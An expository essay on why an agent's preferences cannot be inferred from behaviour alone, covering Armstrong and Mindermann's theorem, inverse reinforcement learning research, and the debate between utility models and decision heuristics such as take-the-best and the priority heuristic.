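Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So the vole's policy rules out no reward function, and the only planners it rules out are those that never produce this policy from any reward function, such as a planner that always has the vole feed.

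The planner in the proof belongs to the first of three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy:

- A fixed planner ignores rewards and always outputs π. The reward function can then be 0 everywhere.
- A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else.
- An anti-greedy planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else.

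There is also a reversed version of every pair. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. If p(R) = π, then −p applied to −R flips the signs back and also gives π. For the vole, the pairs look like this:

| Planner | Feed, shadow | Run, shadow | Feed, light | Run, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, vole dislikes shadows | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nervous, vole only likes food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
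| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, reward for following π | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reversed nervous | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The vole in every row runs from shadows and feeds in the light. The vole in the last row hates food, but eats it because it always chooses what it least wants.

The policy is evidence about the reward only if we have some view about which planners are likely. The vole has four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function. If all assignments are equally likely, every reward function leads to the vole's actual policy with probability 1/4, so observing that policy doesn't make any reward function more likely.

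Someone who has to choose an action for the vole might therefore pick one worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no method of choosing guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind by Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

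If an agent chooses optimally, an observer can reduce the ambiguity about its rewards by watching it in several environments. This doesn't necessarily work if the agent may plan badly. A naturalist could move a vole to a new field, but a fixed planner, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the rewards, can also account for whatever the vole does there.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

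Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, although in most subjects it would rule out explanations that look like cheating, as these do. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

We can turn a program for any pair that fits the policy into a program for the policy itself by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. We can then turn the policy program into a program for each degenerate pair with another short instruction, either to ignore the reward, which gives the fixed planner, or to assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy program outputs, which gives the greedy pair. So the programs for the degenerate pairs can't be much longer than the program for the simplest pair.

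Suppose for the vole with 20 features in its situation, the shortest pair that fits takes 10,000 bits, and none of these conversions adds more than 100 bits. Then each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits. A reversed pair is within 100 bits of the original, because reversing it again restores the original.

The result depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions add at most c bits, for some c that seems intuitively low. Someone could design a language in which the digit 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes billions of digits. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but the designer would have to know that answer beforehand. In ordinary programming languages the conversions take a few lines, so it seems fair to assume these languages are reasonable, although there is no agreed definition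 of the term.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair and the reversed pair is within c bits of the sensible one. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9), and they give three arguments for it.

First, a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about her biases. For example, it has to say how much irrelevant numbers, such as the students' social security numbers, affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, what people count as a bias varies between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one account means adding information that the person's behaviour doesn't contain. Third, people have tried for thousands of years to infer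 what someone really wants from what she does, and nobody has found a simple method.

One reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS said that *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) made a strong and unjustified assumption that the biases remain complex even when the policy is known. The reviewer accepted the explanation in the authors' reply, but still thought the first theorem added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved. Another reviewer complained that the paper included no humans even though it was about human irrationality.

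Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. We could penalise programs that take a long time to run, but the fixed planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But someone could get around this by using the fixed planner in half of the situations and the greedy one, with rewards fitted to the policy, in the other half.

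### The comparison with physics

One critic of the paper objected that its argument would work just as well against physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. A degenerate law that outputs E for any initial conditions is only slightly longer than the shortest program for E. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

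According to the critic, the sensible pair may itself be the shortest way to produce the policy. If it takes 10,000 bits and nothing shorter produces the policy, then the program for the fixed planner has to contain the sensible planner and reward function, plus an instruction to ignore any other reward. That makes it slightly longer than 10,000 bits, so a search that starts with the shortest programs finds the sensible pair first. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. Their three arguments suggest that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if the pair is more complicated than the shortest program for the policy, which might also be very complicated.

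Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, and that unlimited data and computing power would let them finish the job. An observer with the same resources would know a person's entire policy but would still have to decide how to divide it between wants and mistakes. The critic replied that physicists want a division too, because someone with a complete record of everything that ever happens would still need laws to say what would have happened if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet.

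The critic seems right that the conjecture is open and that the paper's arguments for it are fairly weak, but the reversed pair is harder to dismiss. The critic argued that a reversed pair is just the original with a pointless twist, like a double negation added to a theory, and that a search for the shortest program would never reach it. This works for the reversed nervous planner, which needs an extra step to flip the signs. But "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are equally long instructions, so when the planner is greedy, simplicity can't reliably separate the vole that likes food from the vole that hates food and picks what it hates. Physicists can ignore a double negation because it changes no prediction, but a helper who gets this sign wrong will starve the vole.

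The critic doesn't believe that simplicity is enough, and expects the shortest account of human behaviour to have many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components a helper should respect and which it should correct. Preferring simpler accounts may also favour cynical ones. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but gives little, in public, and to ineffective charities. We can say that he cares and has three separate failings, or that he wants people to think he cares. The second account is shorter, but it isn't clear whether that is a good reason to believe it.

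### Information that the policy leaves out

Armstrong later put the argument in terms of information. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, write it as

H(R, p) > H(π),

where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain we are about something. Since the planner and the reward function together determine the policy, we can't know the pair without knowing the policy. But we can know the policy without knowing the pair. A naturalist who thinks the six pairs in the vole's table equally likely, and no others possible, is certain of the policy and still lacks log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

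This version of the argument is easier to accept, but it doesn't refute the critic. A naturalist can be unsure which pair is right even if the right one takes only a short program to write down. The argument does imply that the missing information has to come from somewhere other than the policy.

Separating what a person wants from how badly they plan requires what Armstrong calls normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what the person's rewards are likely to be or what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observed behaviour implies them. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that a red-faced person who shouts insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is a bad thing. Another is that someone's moral values should normally override her tastes when the two conflict. People rarely notice themselves making these assumptions, because nearly everyone they meet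 shares them.

Assuming that animals like food excludes the fixed, anti-greedy and reversed pairs for the vole, but it doesn't distinguish the nervous vole from the one that dislikes shadows. Armstrong expects this problem to arise generally. A couple of bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but others nearly as bad would fit the new requirement. By the time we had excluded all of those, we would have more or less specified the right pair by hand.

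Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a program that recommends videos, which shows why the division matters even to someone who can predict behaviour perfectly. Each simulated user has five preferences, such as a taste in storylines, and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches a video to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ_p how far it is from the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ_R², and depends only on the preferences.

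Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.5, and another has the two values swapped. The user finishes each with a probability of about 58%, but gains 5 from the first and loses 40 on the second. Preferences and weaknesses affect viewing identically, so nobody could tell from viewing records which five features were the preferences. A recommender that knew both and chose videos to get them watched succeeded about 77% of the time, but left users worse off by about 2.4 on average. One that chose what users would like best got videos watched only 46% of the time, but users gained about 3. The conclusion is partly built into the model, since Gorman and Armstrong decided which features would count as preferences. Real weaknesses probably affect behaviour differently from real tastes.

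Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which we could find the missing information inside the agent. Alice has a very strong hand at poker and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have worked out from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program, we could tell which explanation was right by looking inside it. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

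Looking inside an agent only helps if the parts of its program mean what their names suggest, which was the problem with the diagram whose labels had been erased. It also separates some pairs of explanations better than others. If we looked inside the vole and found that it weighs food against other things, we could probably rule out the fixed planner. But the nervous vole and the vole that dislikes shadows both subtract 2 from a reward of 1, and their insides could be identical.

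We could also ask the student what he wanted. He will say he wanted to finish on time, and this settles the matter for most purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think people's own judgements can be the whole solution, because those judgements are unstable. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) presented people with arguments about Allais's lotteries, some changed their minds about which choices were rational. Believing the student is also a normative assumption, since the fixed planner could produce his words as well as his actions. But it is a fairly safe one, and it conveys far more than two or three bits of information.

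### Preferences as a stance

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further, concluding that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose rather than a fact about the world. He compares this with Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent in order to predict it. We take what Armstrong calls the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that we can help her get it. An interpretation can be excellent for predicting what she does but useless for helping her, as the pair with the fixed planner is.

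Armstrong argues that it seems plain to us that other people want things because we use the same mental machinery to predict people and to work out what they want. We imagine ourselves in their position, which predicts them quite well because they are built like us. The interpretation feels like an observation because we can't help making it. For the same reason, "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning, though a theory of electromagnetism is much shorter for anyone without a human mind to reason with. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that can predict and manipulate people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he holds that this conclusion would not be wrong.

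A commenter called Veedrac objected that people objectively have preferences. Veedrac would rather have a happy life than one of pure agony, and anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. Veedrac argued that the many reward functions that fit a person's behaviour show only that the choice of function is arbitrary. We could likewise assign larger numbers to hotter things or to colder ones without changing which things are hotter. Armstrong replied that an outside observer without human empathy wouldn't attribute any specific preferences to us, but that this doesn't matter much because we can use our own empathy and reflection to say what our preferences are.

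Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whichever temperature scale we use, so the scale describes something beyond its own numbers. In Veedrac's example, the corresponding thing is how happiness and agony feel, which isn't part of a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine preferences, but it doesn't rule out that feelings or the brain's structure could. It therefore doesn't establish the claim that preferences are *only* an interpretation.

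### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn someone's biases and rewards together, with as few normative assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, so that evidence about her biases in one task would help with the next. This isn't enough, because a planner that works against its own rewards could be just as consistent. So they tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that the program knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that she plans fairly well.

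Simulated agents stood in for people, moving on a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of agent included perfect planners, agents that looked only a few steps ahead, agents that gave in to nearby temptations, and overconfident agents that underestimated the chance of slipping. A neural network learned to imitate how the agents planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the agents had. They scored the inferred rewards by planning optimally with them and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward the plan earned.

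| How the program modelled the agent's planning | Reward earned, average of all twelve kinds | Reward earned, perfect planner | Perfect planner's moves predicted on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed it was perfect | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed it was noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned it, starting from a good planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
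| Learned it with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The program that did not assume the agent planned well predicted the agent's moves better than any other program, but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. The two successful learners did better on average than the programs that assumed a fixed model. But when Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning procedure that suited the perfect planner, the score for that agent rose to 98.1%. They concluded that the network's poor planning lowered scores by more than learning the biases raised them.

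Work since 2019 has removed much of the practical difficulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses no model of planning. Instead, it trains a network on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward behind it, so that the network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The network came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and it worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method does as well as any method could, as long as the new behaviour is of the same kind as the examples.

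The theorem still holds, because the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. In a simulation, the researchers know the rewards because they chose them. For the student, someone would have to label a record of his month "wanted to finish on time", and that label is a normative assumption. The method does show that people can supply such assumptions as examples instead of stating them as rules.

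Other researchers instead take the rewards as known and infer the biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road that leaves some objects out. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk, or may not have taken the ice into account. The paper fixes the reward at 100 for arriving, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car, which leaves only the second explanation.

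Researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer each one's biases from its routes. They could estimate a tendency to ignore cones much better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car has such bad consequences that even a driver inclined to overlook parked cars usually attends to them, so the bias seldom affects its route. This suggests that the biases that could do the most harm may be the hardest to detect from people's behaviour.

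A known bias can also make it *easier* to see what an agent wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes two prizes close to a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever prize it prefers, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize it likes better.

Most recent methods add one realistic limitation at a time to their model of the agent. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some apparently irrational behaviour as sensible choices made with limited memory. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, and infers the rewards of someone who is still learning the task. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for the situations that reveal most about the limits on someone's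 planning. Each method assumes a particular family of planners. If the real planner lies outside that family, the method still returns a reward function, but as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, that function may not be the agent's own.

Many researchers still assume that people choose rationally apart from some random variation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. They find that both fields rely on this assumption and that both face the problem that many reward functions fit the same choices. The assumption can still be useful. Google researchers inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality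 by 16–24%. Drivers choosing a familiar route probably make few serious mistakes, so separating their wants from their errors matters less in this case.

Looking for the simplest explanation can also lead people to stop explaining behaviour by preferences. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their society, and that even choosing rationally is a script they have learned. It argues that Occam's razor favours this theory because pattern completion is a single mechanism, whereas rational choice theories need both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the theory resembles the fixed planner with a reward of 0, since all the behaviour comes from the planner. But the argument counts mechanisms rather than measuring the length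 of the whole explanation, which must include the learned patterns, and these might take more space to write down than a utility function would.

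## Utility models and heuristics as explanations of human choice

Psychologists and economists who study everyday decisions disagree about how people get from their wants to a choice. Some think a person weighs everything that matters and picks the option with the highest total utility. Others think she follows a short rule and ignores most of the information. In at least one case, the two accounts provably predict the same choices.

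### Take-the-best and its weighted sum

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a heuristic called take-the-best for judging which of two things has more of something. It uses cues, which are facts that are either true (1) or false (0) of each thing. A person who follows the heuristic goes through the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the two things differ, and picks the thing with the 1. A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong judgments a person would make using that cue alone.

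*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies the heuristic to inferring which of two American cities had the higher homelessness rate in the 1980s. The most valid cue, at 0.90, is whether a city has rent control. Los Angeles had it and Chicago didn't, so the heuristic correctly picks Los Angeles. For the same reason, it wrongly picks New York over Chicago. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had rent control, so the heuristic uses the next cue, a low vacancy rate, and correctly picks Chicago.

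Now give three cues the weights 4, 2 and 1. An option with cue values 1, 0, 0 scores 4 and beats an option with 0, 1, 1, which scores 3. Take-the-best picks the first option too. The two methods always agree if the cues are all 0 or 1 and each weight is greater than the sum of all the later ones:

wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + …

The first cue that differs between the options puts one ahead by wᵢ, and the later cues can't close the gap even if they all favour the other. Gigerenzer and colleagues credit this theorem to Martignon and Hoffrage (2002).

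Both conditions are necessary. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the second option would win by 5 to 4. If the first cue could take any value from 0 to 1, an option with cue values of 0.6, 0 and 0 would score 2.4 on the original weights. It would lose to an option with values of 0.5, 1 and 1, which scores 5. A person using take-the-best would still choose the first option, because it is ahead on the first cue.

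When the conditions hold, an observer can't tell from the choices which method someone is using, or even which weights, since 100, 10 and 1 would produce the same choices as 4, 2 and 1. But the methods use different information. In the example, take-the-best needs one cue value for each option and the sum needs three. If an experimenter covered up the last two cues, only the person using the sum would lack information they needed.

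Weights like these are fairly rare. Gigerenzer and colleagues found them in 4 of 20 real prediction tasks. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek (2013) fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets with the cues reduced to 0 or 1. In 32 of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the fitted sums had such weights. Yet in the median dataset, the first cue that differed pointed to the same option as the whole sum in 96% of pairs, so the two explanations would disagree on only about 4% of them. One reason is that an option is often at least as good as its rival on every cue, so nearly any sensible rule favours it.

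Take-the-best can also be more accurate than a method that uses all the information. Across the 20 tasks, it predicted new cases better on average than multiple regression, a standard statistical method for fitting weights. Regression tends to fit chance patterns in a small sample. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) offer an explanation in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They prove that take-the-best and tallying, a heuristic that counts the cues in favour of each option, are both extreme cases of Bayesian reasoning, which makes the contrast between heuristics and full calculation less sharp.

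Tallying is the limiting case of a learner who knows which way each cue points and expects its weight to be near 0, where η measures how far from 0 she thinks it could be. As η shrinks, the evidence influences her less, and her estimate of every weight approaches η√(2/π), or about 0.8η. The weights are tiny but equal, so adding them up amounts to counting cues. With a very large η, she behaves much like someone using regression. With a moderate η, she predicted better than tallying in all 20 tasks.

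We can therefore describe a person who tallies either as ignoring how much each cue matters or as an ideal reasoner with extremely firm expectations. Parpart and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level, so it doesn't require her to actually hold those expectations.

### The priority heuristic

The fiercest dispute has been about gambles. People's choices often don't fit expected utility theory, as Allais's lotteries showed. In another pair of choices, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 times u(4,000), and the second requires it to be less.

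Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, keeps the weighted sum but distorts the amounts and the probabilities. A chance p of gaining x, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)v(x), where

v(x) = x^α and w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and γ at 0.61. With these values, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as only about 79%. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.78 times as much as the certain 3,000, while the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 1.16 times as much as the 25% chance of 3,000, so the theory predicts both majority choices.

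Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, explain the same choices without any multiplication or addition. Someone who follows their heuristic compares two gambles in up to three steps:

1. Compare the smallest amounts the gambles could pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain (rounded to a number such as 10, 20 or 50), choose the gamble with the larger minimum.
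2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger maximum.

In the first choice, the minimums are 0 and 3,000, which differ by much more than the threshold of 500, so she takes the certain 3,000. In the second, both minimums are 0, and the chances of getting nothing are 80% and 75%, which are too close for her to choose on that basis, so she goes on to the third step and takes the chance of 4,000.

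Brandstätter and colleagues then tested the heuristic on 260 problems that other researchers had designed, counting how often it predicted the majority's choice. For prospect theory, they used parameters estimated on a different set of problems.

| Problems | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, average | Prospect theory, fitted to the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 simple choices | 100% | 64% | not tested |
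| 90 choices between gambles with five outcomes | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| 56 choices inferred from the sure amounts people found as good as a gamble | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| 100 random pairs of gambles | 85% | 82% | 99% |
| All 260 | 87% | 77% | not tested |

The last column shows that prospect theory is flexible enough to match nearly all the choices after the fact, but its parameters don't transfer well from one set of problems to another. The priority heuristic has no parameters to adjust, although the order of its steps was chosen based on earlier experiments and a new one with 41 students.

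Success on these problems is weaker evidence that people *use* the heuristic. In many of them, other information favours the same gamble the heuristic picks. A rule can also predict what most people choose in every problem even if few individuals follow it every time.

The heuristic also fails badly when one gamble is much better on average. Given a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19, it predicts that people will choose the 19, because that gamble is 12 percentage points less likely to pay nothing. Most people choose the 88. In a separate set of 450 problems, the heuristic beat its rivals by at least 16 percentage points where the two expected values were about equal, but did worse than its rivals once one value was more than about twice the other. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore restrict it to difficult choices. But people then need a way to recognise a difficult choice without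 calculating expected values, since the heuristic is supposed to replace that calculation. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest that people may instead glance over the gambles for one strikingly large difference.

Some findings are hard for both utility models and heuristics to explain. Michael Birnbaum asked people to choose between two urns. In the first, 85 marbles win $100 and 15 win $50. In the second, 95 marbles win $100 and 5 win $7. Only 20% chose the second urn. He then listed the same prizes by colour, splitting the first urn's $50 marbles into 10 white and 5 blue, and the second urn's $100 marbles into 85 black and 10 yellow. This time 63% chose the second urn. The priority heuristic picks the first urn both times because its smallest prize is larger. Cumulative prospect theory can't explain the switch either, because it gives a prize the same total weight however many colours share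 it.

A better test would be a pattern of choices that is possible under one theory and impossible under the other. Tversky had found one in 1969 with five gambles, running in small steps from a 29% chance of $5.00 to a 46% chance of $4.00. Most people preferred each gamble to the next, which paid less but was slightly more likely to win. Yet 63% preferred the last to the first. The priority heuristic predicts this circle because neighbouring gambles differ by less than 10 points in the chance of winning nothing, while the first and last differ by 17. Prospect theory gives each gamble a single number, so its predictions can't go in a circle.

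The figures are averages over several people, though, and a group's majority preferences can go in a circle even if no individual's do. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A circle counts against prospect theory as an account of individuals only if it appears in one person's choices.

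### Watching people decide

Because the priority heuristic describes steps, it also predicts that people should take longer when a choice requires more of them. Brandstätter and colleagues gave 121 students 40 choices each. With two-outcome gambles, the median time was 9.3 seconds when the first step should decide the choice and 10.1 seconds when all three were needed. With five outcomes, the medians were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds.

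People who weighed everything up might show the same pattern, since close decisions usually take longer. The experiment partly addressed this by varying the difference in expected value. The extra steps added 1.3 seconds when the expected values were similar, but only 0.4 seconds when the values were dissimilar, and that smaller increase could have been chance.

*Process models deserve process data*, a comment on the priority heuristic by Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), argues that models of how people decide should be tested with data on how they decide. One way to collect such data is with Mouselab, a program that hides each amount and probability in a box on the screen until the person moves the mouse over it. Someone who multiplies amounts by probabilities should tend to look at an amount and then at its probability. Someone who follows the priority heuristic should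 compare the two gambles' minimum outcomes before looking at the probabilities. *(Re)Visiting the Decision Factory*, a chapter on this kind of evidence, argues that such data help researchers compare several theories at once and see how individuals differ.

The results are mixed but mostly count against the priority heuristic as a general account. Brandstätter and colleagues cite a 1989 Mouselab study that found patterns consistent with comparing gambles one feature at a time. In other experiments, people looked up information in ways consistent with calculating expected utility. The three studies in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?* measured choices, decision times and information searches, and the results on all three measures conflicted with the heuristic.

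Even a record of everything a person looks at needs interpretation. Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people read all the information before applying the heuristic, so someone who opens every box might still base the decision on a single reason. To test the heuristic, an experimenter has to separate the reading from the deciding, but mouse movements don't show when a person moves from one to the other.

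Different people may also use different methods, or people may change methods with the task. In an experiment that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants played bank consultants who judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. For one group, take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time. For another group, a weighted sum was right that often. As participants received feedback, choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and rarer in the second.

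Computing a weighted sum may take less effort than defenders of heuristics tend to assume. *Fast and effective* reports an experiment in which 26 people chose between job candidates who differed in three to five respects, each with a stated weight. They took about 1.5 seconds per choice and were right about 86% of the time. The researchers classified 59% of them as using a weighted sum and 29% as using take-the-best. If people can weigh several features that quickly, the weighted sum might itself count as a heuristic.

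How people gather information can also affect their choices. Research published in 2025 suggests that people combine ways of switching between options with ways of comparing them that tend to favour the option with the higher expected value. An observer who sees choices that fit expected value might then conclude that the person calculated it, when the choices partly result from how the person searched.

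### Fitting prospect theory to a rule

Suppose someone always follows the priority heuristic, and an observer who doesn't know this fits prospect theory to her choices. He offers her a choice between some chance of $100 and a smaller amount for certain. If the certain amount is at least $10, a tenth of the maximum, the heuristic's first step makes her take it. If it is less, the later steps always lead her to the gamble.

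The gamble therefore seems to be worth about $10 to her whether the chance of winning is 5% or 95%. If the observer assumes that she values money in proportion to its amount, he will conclude that w(0.05) and w(0.95) are both about 0.1. In prospect theory's terms, she overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. This is a fair summary of her choices, but her procedure does not multiply anything by a weight.

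In 2017, Thorsten Pachur, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig fitted prospect theory to choices that various heuristics had produced in computer simulations. The fitted parameters differed between heuristics in ways that reflected, for example, how each one handled probabilities. Such parameters can therefore carry information about a procedure, although they are not parts of it.

On average, real people valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. These values depart from expected value in the same direction as those of the person in the example, but real people clearly respond to the probability. Brandstätter and colleagues would say that many of these gambles lie outside the heuristic's range, because choosing between $10 and a 95% chance of $100 isn't difficult. Their more general point is that researchers observe a pattern of choices, and "overweighting small probabilities"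 is an interpretation of that pattern by people who already assume that choosing involves weights. This point doesn't depend on the priority heuristic being right.

### "As if" explanations

Economists' standard answer to the complaint that people don't calculate utilities is that people choose *as if* they maximised utility, and that we should judge the theory by its predictions. In 1953, Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiard player, who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry but can play well without knowing any.

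Brandstätter and colleagues think this defence has encouraged a long series of repairs to the theory. Whenever people's choices contradict it, someone adds a curve or a parameter and keeps the idea of maximising a sum. In 2010, Gigerenzer and the economist Nathan Berg extended the criticism to behavioural economics as a whole, which claims to be psychologically realistic but often still assumes that people maximise a function, only a more complicated one.

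Friedman's defence of "as if" theories seems fine if we only want to predict where a billiard ball will go on an ordinary table. But suppose we tilt the table slightly and tell the player by how much. A player who really calculates angles can correct his first shot, while one who relies on years of practice on level tables will probably miss until he gets used to the slope. We can't use an "as if" theory to predict which will happen, because it leaves out the difference between the two players.

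In an eighteenth-century game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible endings adds 50 cents to the expected payment, so the total is infinite, but people won't pay even $10 to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by supposing that each extra dollar adds less utility. Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that a utility function that fits what people will pay has to level off so quickly that it fails to explain other choices, and that heuristic accounts fit the game better.

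Someone could accept all this and still equate preferences with patterns of choice, as many economists do. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List reject this behaviourist view and defend mentalism, comparing preferences to electrons, which physicists can't see but infer from what they observe. On their view, a person's choices are only evidence of her preferences.

A mentalist can believe that a person's preferences and priorities are real without believing that the weights in a fitted function are. Someone who uses take-the-best may truly prefer one flat to another and treat rent as more important than location. But even if weights of 4 and 2 predict all her choices, it doesn't follow that rent matters twice as much to her, because weights of 100 and 10 predict them equally well.

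A different problem for behaviourism is that people's answers can depend on how researchers ask about their preferences. People may rank two things in one order when they choose between them and in the opposite order when they put a price on each. If preferences are only patterns in behaviour, these people seem to have one set of preferences for choosing and another for pricing. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, which fits a mentalist view better.

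Walasek and Brown, who doubt that people have a universal scale of value, give the example of a university choosing between two candidates. One has a score of 62 on a measure of research citations and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. If only research or only teaching counts, the choice is easy. But if both count, they think there is no further quantity, such as "academic quality", by which 22 points of research could outweigh 3 points of teaching, so the committee has to decide by one of the two values.

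Suppose the committee hires the better teacher. An economist could say that it acted as if each teaching point were worth more than about 7.3 research points (22/3). One choice isn't enough to tell whether this rate describes how the committee decides or is just arithmetic. If the same rate predicted its next ten appointments, that would be some evidence of a stable trade-off. Walasek and Brown would expect the rate to shift with the value the committee had in mind each time. They admit that it is hard to prove there is no universal scale, and argue mainly that many inconsistencies would be less puzzling without one.

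### Looking for value in the brain

If people computed utilities, neuroscientists might find them in the brain. Many believe they have, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some neurons there fire more when an animal sees a better offer. Their activity reflects several features of the offer, such as the size of the reward and the effort it requires, and it changes as the animal becomes full. It also often predicts what the animal will choose. Brain scans of people show similar correlations.

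Hayden and Niv accept these findings but doubt the usual interpretation. They question the role of value in a strict sense: a single number for each item, on one scale for all kinds of goods, which the brain calculates *before* it compares the options. They think the brain can calculate such numbers when it has to but usually chooses in other ways.

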